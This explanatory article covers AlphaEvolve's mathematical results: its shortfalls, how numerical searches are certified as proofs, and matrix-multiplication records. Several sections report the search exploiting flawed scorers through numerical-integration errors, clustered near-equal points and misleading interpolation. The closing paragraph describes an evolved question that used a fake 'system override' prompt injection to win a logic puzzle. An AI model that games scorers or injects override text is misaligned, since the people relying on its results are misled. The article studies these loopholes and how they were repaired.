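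The longest possible sequence has 1,160 terms. AlphaEvolve reached about 200 before progress slowed, and 380 after a hint about the structure of good sequences. The score was the number of terms before the first violation, plus a fraction measuring how badly the next term broke the rule. This score guides the search, but probably in a misleading direction, because a sequence that works for 300 terms may have no long continuation. Extending it could require changing most of the earlier terms, which would lower the score at first. Georgiev and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve works best when a score improves smoothly and sometimes struggles when it doesn't.

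It also missed known values on several other problems.

| Problem | Best known value | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Longest sequence with discrepancy 2 | 1,160 | 380 |
| Hardy–Littlewood maximal inequality, lower bound on the constant | 1.5675 | about 1.533 |
| Largest exponent c for which a set can have as many as (number of sums)^c differences | 1.2715 | about 1.21 |
| Probability that three random numbers add up to less than twice a fourth | 0.4007 | 0.389 |
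| Smallest distance between 200 points spread over a unit sphere | 0.26099 | 0.26082 |

These failures have different causes. The best known construction for the exponent c uses a high-dimensional shape, an idea AlphaEvolve did not discover within a few hours. In the probability problem, the task is to choose the distribution from which four numbers are drawn independently. AlphaEvolve's 0.389 beat 0.367, which had been the best value for about six months, but Bellec and Fritz then reached 0.4007. For points on a sphere, AlphaEvolve matched the known optimum for 12 points but fell slightly behind as the number of points grew.

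The maximal inequality bounds how large the averages of a function over nearby intervals can be. Mathematicians know that the exact constant is (11 + √61)/12 and that simple candidates such as step functions and bell curves don't attain it. AlphaEvolve reached 1.5080 in search mode. With hints from an older paper, it reached about 1.533, mostly by varying the pattern in the hint.

In many other cases, AlphaEvolve matched the record but did not beat it. One such problem is to find the largest volume of a solid whose corners all lie on a sphere. AlphaEvolve matched roughly the first 60 entries in a public table to all 13 published digits and improved none. Two searches that agree this closely may both have found the optimum, but they could also have stopped at the same inferior solution.

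### Conjectures it did not refute

A single construction can disprove a general conjecture, so the researchers also used AlphaEvolve to look for counterexamples to well-known conjectures. It found none for several of them, including those of Sidorenko, Crouzeix, Smale and Duchi.

Erdős and Gyárfás asked whether a graph in which every point has at least three edges must contain a cycle whose length is a power of two, such as 4, 8 or 16. To search for a counterexample, the researchers turned this yes-or-no question into a score by giving each graph a negative score based on how many of these cycles it had. A graph that met the edge condition and scored zero would have been a counterexample. AlphaEvolve found none with up to 40 points, which leaves open whether a larger one exists.

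A low penalty can also be a poor sign that a counterexample is near. The happy ending problem is to find the smallest number of points in the plane, with no three on a line, that guarantees some k of them are the corners of a convex polygon. Erdős and Szekeres constructed sets of 2^(k−2) points with no such polygon, and the conjecture is that one more point always forces one. For k = 7, a counterexample would be a set of 33 points without a convex seven-sided polygon.

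For k = 7, AlphaEvolve found a set of 33 points with only one such polygon; a set with none would be a counterexample. It also got down to a single polygon for k = 4, 5 and 6, where mathematicians have proved that no counterexample exists, so the last polygon may be impossible to remove for k = 7 as well.

A failed search supports a conjecture only to the extent that the method would have found a counterexample if one existed. The discrepancy problem is a reason for caution, because AlphaEvolve never got past 380 terms even though a valid sequence of 1,160 terms exists.

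## How does a numerical solution become a proven bound?

A numerical search often stops just short of an exact solution. In AlphaEvolve's arrangement of 593 spheres in 11 dimensions, for example, the spheres still overlapped slightly when the search ended. Such a small error suggests that an exact solution lies nearby but doesn't prove that one exists.

A numerical solution can have a tiny error even when no exact solution exists. At x = 0, the expression x² + 10^-30 equals only 10^-30, but no real number makes it zero. At x = 1.4142, the expression x² − 2 misses zero by about 0.00004, a far larger error, but an exact solution does lie nearby. The change of sign proves this, because the expression is negative at 1.4142 and positive at 1.4143, so it must equal zero somewhere in between.

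Each kind of problem needs its own argument to turn a numerical solution into a proven bound. This argument can take a few lines or be harder than the search, depending on the problem.

### Kissing numbers

For the kissing problem, AlphaEvolve placed every sphere centre at distance 2 from the origin and tried to bring this penalty down to zero:

    penalty = sum over all pairs of max(0, 2 − distance between the centres)

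The search can reach zero if the spheres have some room to move. Otherwise, Georgiev and colleagues explain, it can often reach only a tiny positive total. A total below about 10^-20 was small enough for them to make the arrangement exact.

Ordinary computer arithmetic can't measure such a penalty. It keeps about 16 significant digits, so the numbers it can represent just below 2 are about 2.2 × 10^-16 apart. Rounding would erase an overlap of 10^-17, and the computed penalty would be zero. A computed penalty of zero therefore proves that there is no overlap only if the distances exceed 2 by more than the possible rounding error.

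The exact test avoids this difficulty by letting the vectors have any length. It takes a set of nonzero vectors, finds the length M of the longest, and asks whether every two vectors are at least M apart. If they are, any two of them point in directions at least 60 degrees apart. To see this, take two vectors x and y of lengths a and b, with a at least as large as b, and let θ be the angle between them:

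    a² + b² − 2ab cos θ = |x − y|² ≥ M² ≥ a²
    so 2ab cos θ ≤ b²
    so cos θ ≤ b / (2a) ≤ 1/2

If the cosine of the angle between two vectors is at most 1/2, the angle is at least 60 degrees. Scaling both vectors to length 2 doesn't change the angle, so their endpoints are then at least 2 apart. The scaled vectors are therefore valid sphere centres.

If the coordinates are whole numbers, so are the squares of all lengths and distances. A computer can compare these squares without rounding, however large they are. It doesn't need to calculate the stretched vectors, whose coordinates usually involve square roots. Checking all 175,528 pairs of 593 vectors takes only a moment. AlphaEvolve's result used whole-number coordinates, and *GigaEvo* later adopted the same formulation for its kissing-number searches.

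A small example from the three-dimensional problem is the set of 12 vectors with one coordinate equal to 0 and the other two equal to 1 or −1, such as (1, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 1). Each vector has squared length 2, and the smallest squared distance between any two is also 2. The set therefore passes the test, which proves that 12 spheres can touch a central one.

A set that fails the test may still be close to a valid arrangement. Six circles fit around a central circle of the same size, but only if neighbouring directions are exactly 60 degrees apart. Two vectors in the plane with whole-number coordinates can never form this angle, because the tangent of the angle between them is rational or undefined, while the tangent of 60 degrees is √3, which is irrational. So no set of whole-number vectors in two dimensions can pass the test for six circles. In three dimensions, the vectors (1, −1, 0),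 (1, 0, −1), (0, 1, −1) and their negatives pass the test, and they all lie in one plane.

The obvious way to turn decimal coordinates into whole numbers is to multiply them all by a huge number and round. Rounding changes the angles slightly, which is harmless if the spheres have a little room to spare but can ruin a rigid arrangement like the six circles. Some researchers now publish the means of checking a result along with it. Yang and colleagues cite a paper on kissing numbers in dimensions 18 to 96 that comes with "verification packages".

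### Step functions

AlphaEvolve's bounds for the autocorrelation inequalities are much easier to certify. For the first inequality, any list of non-negative step heights, not all zero, defines a valid function, so a small numerical error can't make the search's solution break a constraint. Rounding the heights gives a slightly different function, which proves a slightly different but still valid bound.

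The remaining task is to find the exact peak of the function's convolution with itself, which requires checking only a finite number of points. Suppose the function has n steps of equal width w = 1/(2n) on the interval from −1/4 to 1/4, with heights a_1 to a_n. The convolution of one step with another is a triangle that rises linearly over a distance w and falls linearly over the same distance. The corners of all these triangles lie on one grid with spacing w. The full convolution is the sum of the triangles, so it is a straight line between neighbouring grid points and must reach its peak at a grid point.

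At each grid point, the convolution equals w times the sum of all products a_i × a_j for which i + j has a particular value. The area under the function is w times the sum of the heights. Dividing the peak by the square of the area gives the upper bound:

    2n × (largest sum of a_i × a_j with i + j fixed) / (a_1 + ... + a_n)²

With one step of height a, the bound is 2 × a² / a² = 2. With two steps of heights 2 and 1, the three sums are 2 × 2 = 4, 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4 and 1 × 1 = 1. The largest is 4, so the bound is 4 × 4 / 3² = 16/9.

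| Function | Upper bound |
|---|---|
| One step | 2 |
| Two steps, heights 2 and 1 | 1.7778 |
| 1/√(2x + 1/2) | 1.5708 |
| AlphaEvolve's step function | 1.5032 |

According to Georgiev and colleagues, ten well-chosen steps are enough to beat 1.5708. AlphaEvolve reached 1.5032 after they told it about a method for choosing the direction in which to adjust the heights. The proof needs only the final heights, not how they were found. A decimal stored in a computer is an exact fraction whose denominator is a power of two, so anyone can evaluate the formula in whole-number arithmetic.

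The second autocorrelation inequality also involves the area under the square of the convolution. On a grid interval of width w where the convolution goes from p to q in a straight line, this area is exactly w × (p² + pq + q²) / 3. AlphaEvolve's function for this problem has 50,000 steps, so the calculation is long but routine, with about 1.25 billion different products of heights.

Erdős's minimum overlap problem also requires the function's heights to lie between 0 and 1 and its area to have a fixed value. Rounding may change the area slightly, but a small correction to one height restores it, and the bound can then be computed for the corrected function.

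Step functions thus make the score trustworthy as well as easy to compute. In an early experiment on a related problem, Georgiev and colleagues let AlphaEvolve propose any function, and it found irregular ones that scored impossibly well by exploiting errors in numerical integration.

### Multiplying matrices as an identity

The usual way to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices takes eight multiplications of their entries. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way that takes seven. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, list all seven products, of which two are

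    p1 = a11 × (b12 − b22)
    p2 = (a11 + a12) × b22

Here a11 is the entry in row 1, column 1 of the first matrix, and b12 is the entry in row 1, column 2 of the second. Adding the two products and multiplying out the brackets gives a11 b12 − a11 b22 + a11 b22 + a12 b22. The middle terms cancel, which leaves a11 b12 + a12 b22, the top right entry of the answer. The other three entries are different combinations of the seven products, and a reader can check them the same way.

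A scheme of this kind is an algebraic identity, so comparing a finite number of coefficients is enough to check it for all matrices. Two 4 × 4 matrices and their product have 16 entries each, which gives 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 coefficients. When the scheme is multiplied out, 64 of them must be 1 and the other 4,032 must be 0.

The entries of the first matrix always stay to the left of those of the second, so the identity still holds when the entries are themselves matrices, for which the order of multiplication matters. A 4 × 4 matrix can be treated as a 2 × 2 matrix of 2 × 2 blocks, and using Strassen's scheme at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. A scheme with 48 saves only one, but the saving compounds when the scheme is applied repeatedly to larger matrices. Multiplying two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices involves five levels of 4 × 4 schemes, and using 48 multiplications instead of 49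 at each level cuts the total by about 10 per cent.

AlphaEvolve's programs searched for such schemes by gradually adjusting decimal coefficients to reduce the error. Approximate solutions are especially misleading here, because an approximate scheme can use fewer multiplications than any exact one. Suppose the aim is to compute a0 b0 and a0 b1 + a1 b0. For any small number ε, take the two products

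    p = a0 × b0
    q = (a0 + ε a1) × (b0 + ε b1)

Then (q − p) / ε equals a0 b1 + a1 b0 + ε a1 b1. Shrinking ε makes the error, ε a1 b1, as close to zero as one likes. An exact scheme, however, needs three products. If two were enough, each product would have to be a combination of the two desired expressions, but the only combinations that are a single product are multiples of a0 b0. A search with two products could therefore keep reducing its error without ever reaching an exact solution.

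Google DeepMind had the scorer round every coefficient to the nearest whole or half number before evaluating the multiplication scheme. It also prompted the language model for programs whose solutions were close to such numbers. The evolved program added its own terms that pulled coefficients towards whole and half numbers and penalized large ones. After rounding, the identity either holds exactly or fails. AlphaEvolve reduced the number of multiplications for 14 combinations of matrix sizes, for example from 93 to 90 for a 4 × 5 matrix times a 5 × 6 matrix.

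### Was 48 a record?

The most publicized of these schemes uses complex numbers to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices in 48 multiplications. Google DeepMind described it as the first improvement on Strassen's algorithm in this setting in 56 years, but people already knew of several schemes for other settings that use fewer than Strassen's 49 multiplications.

Some of them rely on the fact that ordinary numbers give the same product in either order. In 1968, Shmuel Winograd published a trick based on the identity

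    a1 b1 + a2 b2 = (a1 + b2) × (a2 + b1) − a1 a2 − b1 b2

The product a1 a2 depends only on a row of the first matrix, and b1 b2 only on a column of the second, so each can be used for several entries of the answer. For 4 × 4 matrices, this also takes 48 products: 32 for the 16 entries, 8 for the rows and 8 for the columns. *Fast Commutative Matrix Algorithm* (2019) has a general formula that gives 46 for this size, and notes that an older method achieved the same count using some divisions by 2. These schemes fail when the entries are blocks, so they can't be applied recursively to larger matrices. Google DeepMind acknowledged such schemes in a footnote.

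AlphaTensor, an earlier DeepMind system, found a scheme in 2022 that works for blocks and takes only 47 multiplications. But the scheme is valid only in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0, so it can't multiply matrices of ordinary numbers.

A more serious challenge to AlphaEvolve's priority came from a paper that Igor Kaporin published in November 2024, six months before AlphaEvolve was announced. Dumas and colleagues note that Kaporin reported a similar result, also with complex numbers. So AlphaEvolve was probably not the first method to reach 48 multiplications over the complex numbers, although its developers had said it was.

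| Multiplications | Scheme | Works for | Can be used on blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | Strassen, applied twice | all numbers | yes |
| 48 | Winograd's trick | all numbers | no |
| 46 | *Fast Commutative Matrix Algorithm* | all numbers | no |
| 47 | AlphaTensor | arithmetic modulo 2 | yes |
| 48 | Kaporin | numbers, with complex coefficients | yes |
| 48 | AlphaEvolve | numbers, with complex coefficients | yes |
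| 48 | Dumas and colleagues | numbers, with rational coefficients | yes |

The complex coefficients also raised doubts about the scheme's usefulness. Ernest Davis (2025), in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, points out that multiplying two complex numbers takes three real multiplications. Using the scheme on real matrices might therefore take from 50 to 144 real multiplications, depending on how many of the 48 products involve complex numbers.

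Dumas and colleagues removed this objection by rewriting the scheme with rational coefficients. They used the fact that, for any invertible matrices U, V and W,

    (U⁻¹ A V) × (V⁻¹ B W) = U⁻¹ (A × B) W

Applying a scheme to the two altered matrices on the left and then undoing the change gives A × B. Together, these steps form a new scheme with the same number of products but different coefficients. A bad choice of U can introduce complex numbers into Strassen's scheme, which doesn't need them. Dumas and colleagues looked for a choice of U that would remove the complex numbers from AlphaEvolve's scheme.

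The scheme's symmetry made the search manageable. Its 48 products fall into a family of 16 and a family of 32, and the symmetries generate each family from a single product. The researchers therefore only had to make one product from each family rational, along with the four symmetries that generate all the other symmetries. They print all 48 new products and include a file for Maple, an algebra program, so anyone can verify the scheme without trusting AlphaEvolve, its scorer or the people who transformed its output.

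*Complex to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication* (2026), by Moran, Schwartz and Yuan, independently confirms that the complex numbers can be removed. It also reports that Kaporin's scheme can't be turned into AlphaEvolve's in this way and needs complex numbers. If so, the two schemes are different discoveries, and AlphaEvolve's is more useful.

An exact scheme can still lose accuracy when a computer runs it on rounded numbers, because it adds and subtracts many intermediate results. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic studied this loss of accuracy separately in *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026). Besides its 48 multiplications, the rational scheme needs 315 additions and simple scalings, which can easily outweigh the benefit of fewer multiplications on small matrices. Dumas and colleagues consider the rational version a first step towards practical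 use, and say that an efficient program will also have to limit memory use.

For very large matrices, the number of operations in the 48-product scheme grows like n^2.7925, compared with about n^2.807 for Strassen's. Davis notes that theorists already had methods with an exponent of about 2.37, though these are completely impractical. In November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the best possible exponent is exactly 9/4, as Andreas Maier reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026).

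### Results that need another step

Some problems consist of equations that must hold exactly, so a numerical solution can't be safely rounded. For example, a spherical design is a finite set of points on a sphere over which every polynomial up to a certain degree has the same average as it does over the whole sphere. The six corners of a regular octahedron form one. If they lie on the coordinate axes at distance 1 from the centre, the average of x² over the corners is 2/6, the same as over the whole sphere. Moving one corner slightly along the sphere would make some of these averages wrong.

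Another problem is to arrange infinitely long cylinders of equal radius so that they all touch one another. Two cylinders touch only if the distance between their axes is exactly twice the radius. Georgiev and colleagues found that searches were faster and more successful when they scored an arrangement by these distances rather than by the number of touching pairs. The score measures how close the arrangement is to meeting the distance condition for every pair, but it doesn't establish whether an exact solution exists.

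A spherical design with an error of 10^-8 may therefore not correspond to an exact design, and even an error of 10^-23 for touching cylinders does not by itself prove that an exact arrangement exists. A proof also requires knowing how quickly the error changes when the points or cylinders move. For one equation in one unknown, suppose the expression changes at a rate of at least s everywhere within a distance r of the approximate solution. If the error is at most s × r, an exact solution lies within that distance. For x² − 2 at 1.4142, the rate is at least 2.8 within a distance of 0.01, so the test allows an error of up to 0.028, and the actual error is about 0.00004. For x² + 10^-30 at 0, the rate is zero and the test fails, which is correct because the expression is never zero for real x.

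Mathematicians have similar tests for many equations in many unknowns. A computer can apply them rigorously with interval arithmetic, which replaces each rounded number with a lower and an upper limit between which the true value must lie. The tests usually work well when there are as many unknowns as equations. They are harder to apply when there are more equations than unknowns, because a small change that corrects one equation may introduce an error in another.

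Small violations are easier to fix in packing problems. Suppose a scorer for the problem of 26 circles in a unit square lets circles overlap, or stick out of the square, by up to 10^-6. Reducing every radius by 10^-6 removes all these violations and lowers the total radius by only 0.000026. The new total is a proven bound, slightly worse than the score. This loss hardly matters when comparing totals of 2.635 and 2.636, but it could reverse the order of two packings that differ only in the fifth decimal place. The same fix doesn't work for the kissing problem, because all the spheres must keep the same size and the answer is a whole number.

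Computed areas can be uncertain too. In a version of the Kakeya needle problem, thin triangles with different slopes are slid along a line so that together they cover as little area as possible. Georgiev and colleagues calculated the areas with a standard geometry library and then checked them by testing large numbers of points. Agreement between two approximate methods makes a programming error less likely, but it doesn't establish the exact area. An exact calculation would be possible here, because triangles whose corners have rational coordinates cover a region with a rational area.

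### When the check is too slow

Sometimes an exact check is too slow for a search that has to run it thousands of times. Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta (2025) had this problem in *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures*, when they used AlphaEvolve to study the limits of fast algorithms.

One problem required a special kind of graph with a large cut, which is a division of the graph's points into two groups with many edges running between them. Finding the largest cut in a big graph can take exponential time, so each program output a cut along with its graph. The scorer only had to check that the graph was of the right kind and count the edges that crossed the cut. A poor cut would give the graph a lower score than it deserved, but never a higher one. For graphs in which every point has four edges, this method raised the largest known fraction of edges in a cut from 7/8 to 113/124.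 For a related problem, AlphaEvolve produced a graph with 163 points.

This shortcut doesn't help when a proof has to cover every possible division. Nagda and colleagues also studied MAX-4-CUT, the problem of dividing the points of a graph into four groups so that as many edges as possible join different groups. They proved that, unless P equals NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 0.987 times the best possible number of such edges. The previous limit was 0.9883.

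The proof uses a gadget, a small graph that stands for an equation. Replacing every equation in a large system with a copy of the gadget turns the system into a MAX-4-CUT problem. The graph has a better division if most of the equations can hold at once than if few can. An algorithm that came close enough to the best division could therefore distinguish these two kinds of system, which is known to be hard. This argument is proven to work for any suitable gadget, so one finite graph leads to a theorem about graphs of every size.

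AlphaEvolve looked for gadgets that give a stronger limit. The best one it found for MAX-4-CUT has 19 points. The search used decimal edge weights, which the researchers scaled and rounded so that each became a whole number of parallel edges, at most 1,429. Checking such a gadget by brute force means going through roughly 4^19 (about 275 billion) cases.

Nagda and colleagues therefore also used AlphaEvolve to speed up the checker. They scored each candidate checker by the size of the graphs it could handle in an average of one second. The final version for MAX-4-CUT skips sets of divisions once it shows that none of them beats the best one found so far. It was 10,000 times as fast as brute force on graphs of 19 points. Another evolved checker, for the version of the problem with three groups, was faster by a similar factor on graphs of 14 points.

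A search that rewards speed can easily produce a checker that is fast because it is wrong. Nagda and colleagues tested every candidate on graphs from 20 different random models and had a separate language model judge whether the code was correct. Either safeguard alone let some wrong checkers through, but the researchers read the code themselves and found that the two together were sufficient. Brute force was too slow to compute the correct answers for the largest test graphs, so they used answers from earlier evolved checkers that had passed the same tests. An undetected mistake could therefore have carried over from one checker to the next.

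The theorems don't depend on these fast checkers, because the researchers checked the final gadgets again by brute force. Brute force was too slow to use during the search. It would take almost three hours to check a single gadget of 19 points, about 10,000 times as long as the fast checker, which needed roughly one second. But only the few gadgets used in the proofs needed the slow check. Brute force would have exposed the mistake if a fast checker had overrated one of them. A fast checker could also have underrated a good gadget, but then the researchers would only have missed a stronger theorem.

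Google Research's *AI as a research partner* describes two acceptable ways to confirm a mathematical result from an AI system: a proof that a computer can check without human help, or certification by an expert. The MAX-4-CUT theorem needed both. A computer checked the gadget's properties, and people proved that a gadget with those properties implies the theorem.

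## When a score looks too good, is it an exploit or a discovery?

On the first problem that Georgiev and colleagues tried with AlphaEvolve, the search ended with scores above a proven upper bound. The task is to find a function that overlaps heavily with shifted copies of itself. For each shift from 0 to 1, one multiplies the function by its shifted copy and takes the area under the product. The score is the smallest of these areas, divided by the square of the area under the function. Mathematicians had proved that the best possible score lies between 0.37 and 0.411, so any score above 0.411 had to be an error.

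Before the team thought of search mode, they let AlphaEvolve propose any function and estimated the areas by numerical integration, which uses the function's height at a limited number of points. Every time, AlphaEvolve eventually proposed a highly irregular function that exploited errors in the estimate.

For example, suppose a scorer estimated the area under sin²(10πx) between 0 and 1 using only its height at multiples of 0.1. The function is zero at all of those points, so the scorer would calculate an area of zero, although the true area is 1/2. If it used different points for the product, it would divide a positive number by zero.

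Georgiev and colleagues suggest that a second attempt use step functions with bounded heights and steps of a fixed width, which worked well on all the related problems and leave no integration error to exploit. They report no new bound for the original problem.

### Distances that are almost equal

Paul Erdős asked whether every convex polygon has a vertex with no four other vertices at the same distance from it. A counterexample would be a convex polygon in which every vertex has four others at the same distance from it. One might exist, because Danzer found a convex polygon in which every vertex has three others at the same distance from it.

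In *math discovery at scale*, a blog post about the project, Terence Tao (2025) describes the team's search for a counterexample. Their first scorer treated distances as equal if they agreed to high numerical precision, and AlphaEvolve promptly placed many of the points in almost the same location.

Such a polygon is easy to build by hand from an equilateral triangle with sides of length 1, by replacing each corner with four vertices less than 10^-10 apart. From any of the 12 vertices, the distances to the four vertices at another corner differ by less than 10^-10. A scorer with a tolerance of 10^-9 would treat those distances as equal and accept the polygon as settling Erdős's question.

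The repaired scorer scales the polygon so that its greatest width is 1. For each vertex, it picks the four distances to other vertices that are closest to equal and measures how much they differ. It then divides this mismatch by the square of the polygon's shortest side. If a cluster of vertices has width δ, the mismatch is usually about δ, so the quotient is about 1/δ and gets worse as the cluster shrinks.

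The divisor must be δ² rather than δ. Suppose the four clustered vertices lie almost along a line perpendicular to the direction from which the other vertex views them. Their distances from that vertex then differ by only about δ², so dividing by δ would still reward a smaller cluster. Dividing by δ² removes this reward. With this change, AlphaEvolve found polygons in which every vertex has three others at equal distances, but none in which every vertex has four others at equal distances.

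The team took similar precautions on other problems. In the happy ending problem, any set with two points too close together, or three points almost on a line, scored minus infinity. In the touching cylinders problem, when two axes are nearly parallel, the usual formula for the distance between them divides one tiny number by another, and rounding errors can dominate the result. The team therefore required the cylinders to touch inside a cube with sides of length 100.

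A tolerance can also make a scorer slightly stricter than necessary. The block-stacking problem is to pile n blocks of length 1 at the edge of a table so that the top one sticks out as far as possible. The greatest overhang is half of 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/n, or about 1.1417 for five blocks. The scorer rejected a stack unless its centre of gravity was behind the table's edge by more than a small tolerance, so a rounding error couldn't make a stack that tips over the edge look stable. AlphaEvolve's program used the correct formula and subtracted twice the tolerance, which reduces the overhang by a negligible amount.

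### What happens between the sample points

The search for flat polynomials shows how much a scorer can miss between the points it tests. Each polynomial p has coefficients of 1 or −1, and the aim is to keep |p(z)| / √(n + 1), where n is the degree, as close to 1 as possible everywhere on the unit circle (the complex numbers at distance 1 from zero). Erdős conjectured that such polynomials can't come arbitrarily close to perfect flatness, however high their degree.

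The polynomial 1 + z + z² − z³ seems to refute this if one tests it only at the four points 1, i, −1 and −i. Its size is 2 at each point, and √(3 + 1) is also 2, so the ratio is always 1. But between those points, the ratio falls to 0.48 and rises to 1.33. Georgiev and colleagues scored polynomials on a limited number of points during the search, then tested the final ones on more points. A finer sample makes a missed peak less likely but doesn't rule one out.

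A scorer that tests only a sample of points can miss a counterexample, but it cannot produce a false one when a single point is enough to disprove the conjecture. Schmeisser's conjecture is an example. It concerns polynomials whose roots all lie within distance 1 of zero, and it states that every point in the convex hull of the roots (the smallest convex region containing them) is within distance 1 of a critical point, where the polynomial's derivative is zero. The scorer tested only some points of the hull, such as midpoints between roots. If any of them had been further than 1 from every critical point, that point alone would have disproved the conjecture.

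The uncertainty-principle problem involves a risky kind of sampling because the score depends on where a function last changes sign, and a smaller value is better. AlphaEvolve built its functions from polynomials with several double roots, where the graph touches zero without crossing it. In the version with six double roots, the polynomial last crosses zero at about 2.06, then touches it at six larger values, the largest being about 53.8. Dividing the last crossing by 2π gives the bound, 0.328.

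If the graph dips very slightly below zero near 53.8, the last crossing is there and the true bound is about 8.6, which is useless. A scorer using ordinary computer arithmetic could easily miss the dip and still report 0.328. Georgiev and colleagues compared a fast scorer of this kind, which they call leaky, with a slower one that used exact fractions. They report the trade-off between speed and accuracy but no specific exploit. For a related sphere-packing problem, they had to use extra digits and exact fractions.

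In the moving sofa problem, the sample is a list of moments in time. AlphaEvolve describes the sofa's path as a series of positions, and a scorer that checks only those positions does not check the movement between them. With two positions, a sofa 1 unit wide and 1,000 units long could lie in one arm of the corridor and then appear in the other. Its area would be 1,000, hundreds of times the true maximum.

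Tao explains that the team prevented this by counting only the parts of the sofa that they could prove stayed inside throughout. If no point moves more than 0.001 between two recorded positions, a point that is more than 0.001 from the walls at both positions can't have passed through one in between. In three dimensions, the team smoothed the path into very small movements and represented the sofa as a cloud of points. Standard software for intersecting solid shapes was too slow, and its errors often grew out of control after thousands of intersections.

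### Straight lines under a curved boundary

A scorer can calculate accurately and still measure the wrong quantity. The clearest case comes from the problem of finding the lowest possible triangle density for each edge density in very large graphs. Edge density is the fraction of pairs of points joined by an edge, and triangle density is the fraction of triples in which all three pairs are joined.

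Mathematicians already knew the answer, so the problem served as a test. To make it harder, Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for 100 lists of numbers without telling it what they were for. Each list described a graph. The scorer plotted each graph's edge density against its triangle density, joined neighbouring points with straight lines, and measured the area underneath. AlphaEvolve had to make this area as small as possible.

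The resulting area was smaller than the area under the optimal curve because the lines between the graphs were wrong, although every graph was genuine.

Two simple graphs show why. The first has two equal groups of points, with every pair from different groups joined. Its edge density is 1/2 and it has no triangles. The second has three equal groups joined in the same way. Its edge density is 2/3 and its triangle density is 2/9. The straight line between these two results gives a triangle density of 0.1333 at an edge density of 0.6.

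No graph with that edge density has so few triangles. The graph with the fewest also has three groups, but they contain about 43.9, 43.9 and 12.3 per cent of the points. Its triangle density is 6 × 0.4387 × 0.4387 × 0.1225, or about 0.1415, which Razborov proved is the minimum. The true curve bulges upwards between edge densities of 1/2 and 2/3, so a straight line joining two points on that stretch passes below the curve. AlphaEvolve had chosen graphs whose connecting lines cut off as much of the bulge as possible.

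The repair uses two facts about triangle density. First, removing edges never creates a triangle, so if a graph has triangle density t, a triangle density of at most t is achievable at every lower edge density. Second, raising the edge density by ε raises the triangle density by at most about 3ε. A graph on n points has about n²/2 pairs and n³/6 triples, so the increase adds about εn²/2 edges. Each new edge belongs to fewer than n triangles, so the number of triangles rises by at most about εn³/2, which is 3ε as a fraction of all triples.

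The new scorer draws a horizontal line to the left of each point and a line with slope 3 to its right. It uses the lowest line at each edge density. At 0.6, the graph with two groups gives an upper bound of 0 + 3 × 0.1 = 0.3, and the graph with three groups gives 2/9, or about 0.2222. The scorer uses 0.2222, which is far from the best value but valid as an upper bound.

| Method | Triangle density at 0.6 | Area between edge densities 1/2 and 2/3 |
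|---|---|---|
| Straight line between the two graphs | 0.1333 | 0.0185 |
| True minimum | 0.1415 | 0.0194 |
| Slope-3 rule with the two graphs | 0.2222 | 0.0288 |
| Slope-3 rule with the best graph at 0.6 added | 0.1415 | 0.0245 |

Under the new rule, AlphaEvolve could lower the area only by finding good graphs in the gaps, and could never get below the true curve. Its solutions then converged to the right answer.

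The autocorrelation problem with negative values, described earlier, had a similar mismatch. AlphaEvolve's function proved a bound, but for a different inequality from the stated one.

### Sizes that the scorer never tried

A score may be right for every size tested and still mislead people about other sizes. Georgiev and colleagues encountered this in a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which asks for the fewest rectangular tiles that can be placed on an n × n grid so that each row and each column has exactly one uncovered square. A simple arrangement uses 2n − 2 tiles, but the minimum is n + 2√n − 3, rounded up. For n = 36, the simple arrangement uses 70 tiles and the minimum is 45.

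The score was the number of tiles plus a penalty for invalid arrangements. The penalty was infinite for overlapping tiles and finite for a row or column with the wrong number of uncovered squares. The finite penalty was large enough to block the obvious shortcut of covering the whole 36 × 36 grid with a single tile. That leaves all 36 rows and 36 columns without an uncovered square, so it scores 1 + 72 = 73, far worse than 45.

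The researchers asked for a program that worked for every n, but the scorer tested only perfect squares. AlphaEvolve found programs that were optimal for all of those. When the researchers ran one of them on other values of n, it was optimal for some and worse for the rest. The best arrangement for perfect squares differs slightly from the general one, and the scorer did not reward programs for handling both. This was not an exploit, since the tilings were valid and the Olympiad's grid had n = 2,025 = 45², a perfect square, but the score was not evidence that the program was optimal for all n.

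The same problem arose in a subtler form with sums and products. Here the set has N numbers, all arithmetic is modulo a prime p, and N is about √p. Some sets have fewer distinct sums of two members, and others have fewer distinct products. The question is how small the larger of these two counts can be as p grows. Earlier constructions achieved roughly N^(3/2), and the proven lower bound is roughly N^(5/4).

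For primes near a billion, AlphaEvolve found sets with a count slightly below N^(3/2). The sets were real and the counts were correct. To find out whether the exponent had improved, the researchers used Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, to help them study how the program built its sets. The program started from Gaussian integers, which are complex numbers a + bi with whole numbers a and b, and chose those whose norms a² + b² had only small prime factors. It then converted them into numbers modulo p.

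Erdős and Szemerédi had used a similar idea for ordinary whole numbers. Their construction has an exponent of the form 2 − c / log log N, for some constant c. The exponent approaches 2 as N grows, but extremely slowly. With c = 1, it is about 1.57 when N is 31,600, roughly the size of AlphaEvolve's sets, and still only 1.82 when N is 10^100. A test at practical sizes would show a saving that disappears in the limit. Georgiev and colleagues concluded that AlphaEvolve's improvement was an effect of small sizes, and they advise caution wherever convergence is this slow.

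### When a language model answers the questions

Georgiev and colleagues also tried two artificial problems in which the evolved programs could call language models. One was a guessing game in which a program had to identify hidden functions. The program could pay to see a function's value at a point, or pay more to ask a language model a question. The other was a set of logic puzzles in which a player must find a prize by asking questions, and some answers may be lies.

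The paper lists unreliable calls to cheap models among the loopholes that AlphaEvolve exploited. Readers commenting on Tao's post pointed out an example from the logic puzzles, in which an evolved question got a perfect score after opening with a fake "system override" that told the answering model to suspend its other instructions and speak only the truth. One reader described this as a prompt injection attack, which is text written to make a model ignore its instructions.

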